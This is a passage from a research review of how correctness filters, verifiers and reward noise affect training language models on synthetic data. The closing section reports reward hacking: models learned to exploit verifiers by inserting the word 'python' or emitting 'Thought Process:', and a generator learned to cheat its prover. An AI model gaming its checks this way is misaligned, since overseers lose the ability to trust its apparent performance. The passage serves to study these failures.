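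A problem that all ten programs solve well by the same method would have a divergence of zero, and one with ten different mediocre attempts would have a divergence of 1. Filtering by divergence therefore selects tasks, so its success doesn't contradict the other two studies. Guha and colleagues also gained from choosing questions. When they kept the mathematics questions to which a GPT model gave the longest responses, the trained model scored 66.0 on mathematics, compared with 56.6 when they chose questions at random.

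### What the comparisons hold constant

A correctness filter removes wrong answers, but it also changes the amount of data and the mix of problems. The next table shows which of these two changes each comparison controls for. The last column is the score with the filtered or passing answers minus the score with the alternative.

| Comparison | Same amount of data? | Same problems? | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
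| Ahmad and colleagues, passing or all solutions | No | No | −7.1 |
| Ahmad and colleagues, passing or failing solutions | Yes | No | −5.3 |
| Guha and colleagues, GPT-approved or random mathematics answers | Yes | No | −3.4 |
| SelfCodeAlign, passing or random answers | Yes | No | +3.6 |
| Cohere, passing or failing solutions | Yes | Yes | +3 |

Only the Cohere experiment kept both the problems and the amount of data the same, and in that experiment training on passing solutions worked better. This suggests that correct answers do help, and that the filters in the first three rows hurt the model in some other way.

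Filtering is most likely to do damage by removing hard problems. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failing solutions came from harder questions than the passing ones. Cohere's team found that doubling the share of hard problems in the mix added 6 points, twice the gain from correctness. The two experiments used different models and tests, so the figures can't be subtracted directly, but a filter that removes hard problems to get correct answers could easily do more harm than good. Training on passing and failing solutions to the same questions would have settled the matter for DeepSeek-R1's data.

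Losing data probably matters less. The failing set in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment was a third of the size of the full set, yet training on it lowered the LiveCodeBench score by only 1.8 points. The failing set's harder questions may have made up for some of the missing data. The random halves in *OpenThoughts* give a cleaner estimate, because only the amount of data changed. Halving the data lowered scores by 0.8 points in mathematics, 2.3 in code and 3.1 in science. A filter that removes half the data helps only if its selection raises scores by more than these amounts.

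### Wrong answers that still teach something

A response can reach a wrong answer and still contain useful reasoning. In ordinary instruction tuning, every token of a response has the same weight. Guha and colleagues found an average of 11,600 tokens of reasoning per example in one sample of their data. If a response of that length has one wrong token, such as a minus sign in the last line, the error is less than 0.01% of the tokens the model learns to predict from it. GPT-3's outputs in Self-Instruct averaged 19 words, so a wrong answer there could easily be the whole response.

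The reasoning is valuable. When Guha and colleagues removed the passages where the model reconsiders its work, often starting with words such as "wait", the average length dropped to 300 tokens and the trained model's scores fell by about half. But this experiment doesn't show whether a good argument with a wrong conclusion is as useful as a fully correct one. Solutions that fail every test may also contain much worse mistakes than a sign error.

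Another possibility is that training mostly teaches a model how to respond, as the gain from SelfCodeAlign's failing answers suggested. The gain from rewriting GPT-3's answers doesn't show whether this is true, because rewriting probably improved both style and accuracy. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though it did worse on average on the benchmarks. In mathematics its student scored 71.6, compared with 64.8 for DeepSeek-R1's. Something about the way QwQ-32B wrote its answers evidently mattered more than its own ability.

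These two explanations are hard to separate because reasoning is partly a way of responding. From a wrong solution, a model can still learn the habit of checking its work, which may later lead it to right answers.

### Filters that keep the wrong examples

The verifier may also be the problem. Suppose the tests in *OpenCodeReasoning* had the error rates that Cai and colleagues measured for the original CodeContests tests, which accepted 85% of right solutions and 18% of wrong ones. About 34% of DeepSeek-R1's solutions passed. If $x$ is the share that were really right, then

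$$0.85x + 0.18(1-x) = 0.34$$

so $x$ is about 0.24, and only about 60% of the "passing" set would be right. The real figure could be quite different, because Cai and colleagues measured the tests on other programs, and Ahmad and colleagues ran at most 50 tests per solution. But the contrast between the two training sets was probably weaker than the labels "correct" and "incorrect" imply.

Guha and colleagues also tried unit tests written by GPT-4o-mini. They trained one model on 16,000 examples whose Python code passed the tests and another on 16,000 random examples. The first model scored 36.0% on LiveCodeBench and the second scored 38.5%. The datasets were the same size, so the tests either let through too many bad solutions or rejected too many useful ones, whether because the tests were faulty or because the problems were hard.

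The choice of verifier made a much larger difference in mathematics. Guha and colleagues filtered the answers in OpenThoughts-114K once with a language model and once with Math-Verify, a program that extracts final answers and compares them. Filtering with the language model left 114,000 examples, and filtering with Math-Verify left 83,000. The model trained on the larger set scored 44.0% on AIME 2025, and the model trained on the smaller set scored 22.7%. AIME has only 30 problems and the datasets differed in size, but the gap is so large that Math-Verify probably rejected many useful answers.

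A faulty verifier can also distort the final test. The model trained on the Math-Verify data scored 55.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, under the default grader and 82.2% when graded by Math-Verify. Changing only the grader raised the score by 27 points, far more than almost any effect of filtering in these studies.

### Why verification should help in theory

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) makes the theoretical case for filtering. It examines how good a verifier has to be to prevent model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models train on data generated by other models.

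The simplest version of their model has two overlapping clouds of points, each with its own label. A generator labels the points and gets a share $e$ of them wrong. A verifier keeps a share $s$ of the correctly labelled points and a share $f$ of the wrongly labelled ones, deciding on each point independently. A new classifier, which separates the clouds with a straight boundary, trains on the points the verifier keeps.

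With unlimited data, the new classifier matches the best possible classifier everywhere if

$$e < \frac{1}{1+f/s}$$

and is wrong everywhere if $e$ is above that limit. The reason is that the verifier keeps $(1-e)s$ right labels for every $ef$ wrong ones, and the condition says that the right ones outnumber the wrong ones. There are only two labels, so every wrong label pushes the classifier towards the opposite answer, and with enough data the majority wins.

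In the earlier example, the weak and strong tests both had $s = 0.95$, but $f$ was $0.30$ for the weak tests and $0.02$ for the strong ones.

| Verifier | Highest error rate the generator can have |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Weak tests | 76% |
| Strong tests | 98% |
| Perfect | 100% |

An imperfect verifier can therefore be good enough. If a generator gets 95% of hard tasks wrong, only the strong tests, not the weak ones, would filter the data well enough to make it usable. The first row may also explain why filtering did so little in *OpenThoughts*. In theory, if a strong teacher is right more than half the time, a model can learn from unfiltered data as long as there is enough of it.

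Real instruction data doesn't fit this theory exactly. A contest problem can have many different wrong answers, so they don't combine against the right one as they would if there were only two possible labels. Data is also limited. In a simulation with a fairly weak verifier, Feng and colleagues got better results from about 10,000 selected examples than from a larger number, perhaps because with more data the new model also learned the verifier's mistakes more thoroughly.

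They also tested the idea on real models. A small model trained on 200,000 examples learned to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, which a program can calculate exactly. This generator then labelled millions of new matrices. A new model trained on 10 million of these unchecked labels did worse than the generator, although it had 50 times as much data. When a verifier kept only predictions within 1% of the true values, the new model's accuracy nearly doubled. Even with a verifier that let through about half of the wrong predictions, the new model beat the generator.

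The second test used news summaries generated by Llama 2. The ideal verifier selected the summaries that overlapped most with a human-written one. Training on the top 12.5% gave better results than training on the full set of human-written summaries. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to select the data worked no better than choosing at random. When Llama 2 selected from its own summaries, the trained model did improve. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 picked examples that were easy to learn from. A model that writes better summaries isn't necessarily better at selecting them, so a developer has to measure $s$ and $f$ on the generator's actual output.

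### When the check becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the verifier's verdict is the reward. The usual method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question and makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of what happens when the verifier makes mistakes.

If the mistakes are random, a right answer earns a reward with probability $s$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. The average advantage of being right is

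$$J = s - f$$

When $J$ is positive, training improves the model, and a smaller $J$ mainly slows the improvement. When $J$ is zero, the reward gives no information about which answers are right, and when it is negative, training teaches the model to give wrong answers. The weak tests have a $J$ of 0.65 and the strong tests 0.93, so a model would learn about 70% as fast with the weak ones. If only 5% of answers are right, filtering with the weak tests leaves a dataset in which 86% of the answers are wrong. Reinforcement learning works much better with the same tests, because it also learns from the answers they reject.

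Experiments with random mistakes mostly agree. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best unit-test reward only from 0.892 to 0.869. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs, and choosing the best point in each run hides any later decline. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result from Lv and colleagues. With rewards reversed for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% reversed.

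*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that wrong reference answers harm training. Some earlier experiments had seemed to show that models could learn from entirely wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang rechecked such data and found that some of the "wrong" answers were right (16.4%, according to Gupta and Joshi). After Zhu and Kang removed these, models trained on the remaining wrong answers did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on correct ones. Real mistakes by human annotators lowered accuracy by 5–12% on a task that turns questions into database queries.

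The two sides tested different kinds of mistake. If the verifier errs at random on each attempt, a right answer still receives more reward on average than a wrong one, but if the recorded answer is wrong, the right answer to that question is never rewarded. Synthetic data has the second problem whenever the generator records a wrong answer, and the damage is likely to be greatest when the model being trained makes the same mistake.

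### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

Some models have improved even with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned regardless of its answers, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, which limits how far each update can change the model, reinforces whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems by writing code without running it, a habit that happens to help, and the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%.

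*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to the model having seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by tracing the gains to particular layers of the model that help recall memorised answers.

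*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. In its analysis, clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's output less varied and carries no useful information about the answers. It also reports gains in models from families other than Qwen, and Qwen's memorisation of test problems can't explain those. The cause is still unsettled. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the dispute affects much of the other evidence.

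A later experiment suggests that correct rewards do matter on new kinds of problem. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on open-ended coding problems with random rewards, its FrontierCS score rose only from 1.8 to 3.0. Using the real scores as rewards on the same problems raised it to 11.2.

### Mistakes that a model can exploit

Reinforcement learning can turn a verifier's rare mistake into a common one. Egashira and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarise, trained a model on arithmetic tasks with a verifier that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. In another case, an LLM judge tended to approve responses that opened like reasoning, and by the end 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

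A student model trained on a fixed dataset can copy mistakes that got past the filter, but it can't search for new ones. Repeated rounds of filtering and training are closer to reinforcement learning, which is why VeruSyn's generator learned to cheat its prover more with each unfiltered round.

However, a model doesn't learn to exploit every weakness in the checks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang in which incomplete unit tests for basic Python problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points. Accuracy on separate problems hardly changed, and the share of wrong programs that passed the tests didn't grow over 800 training steps.
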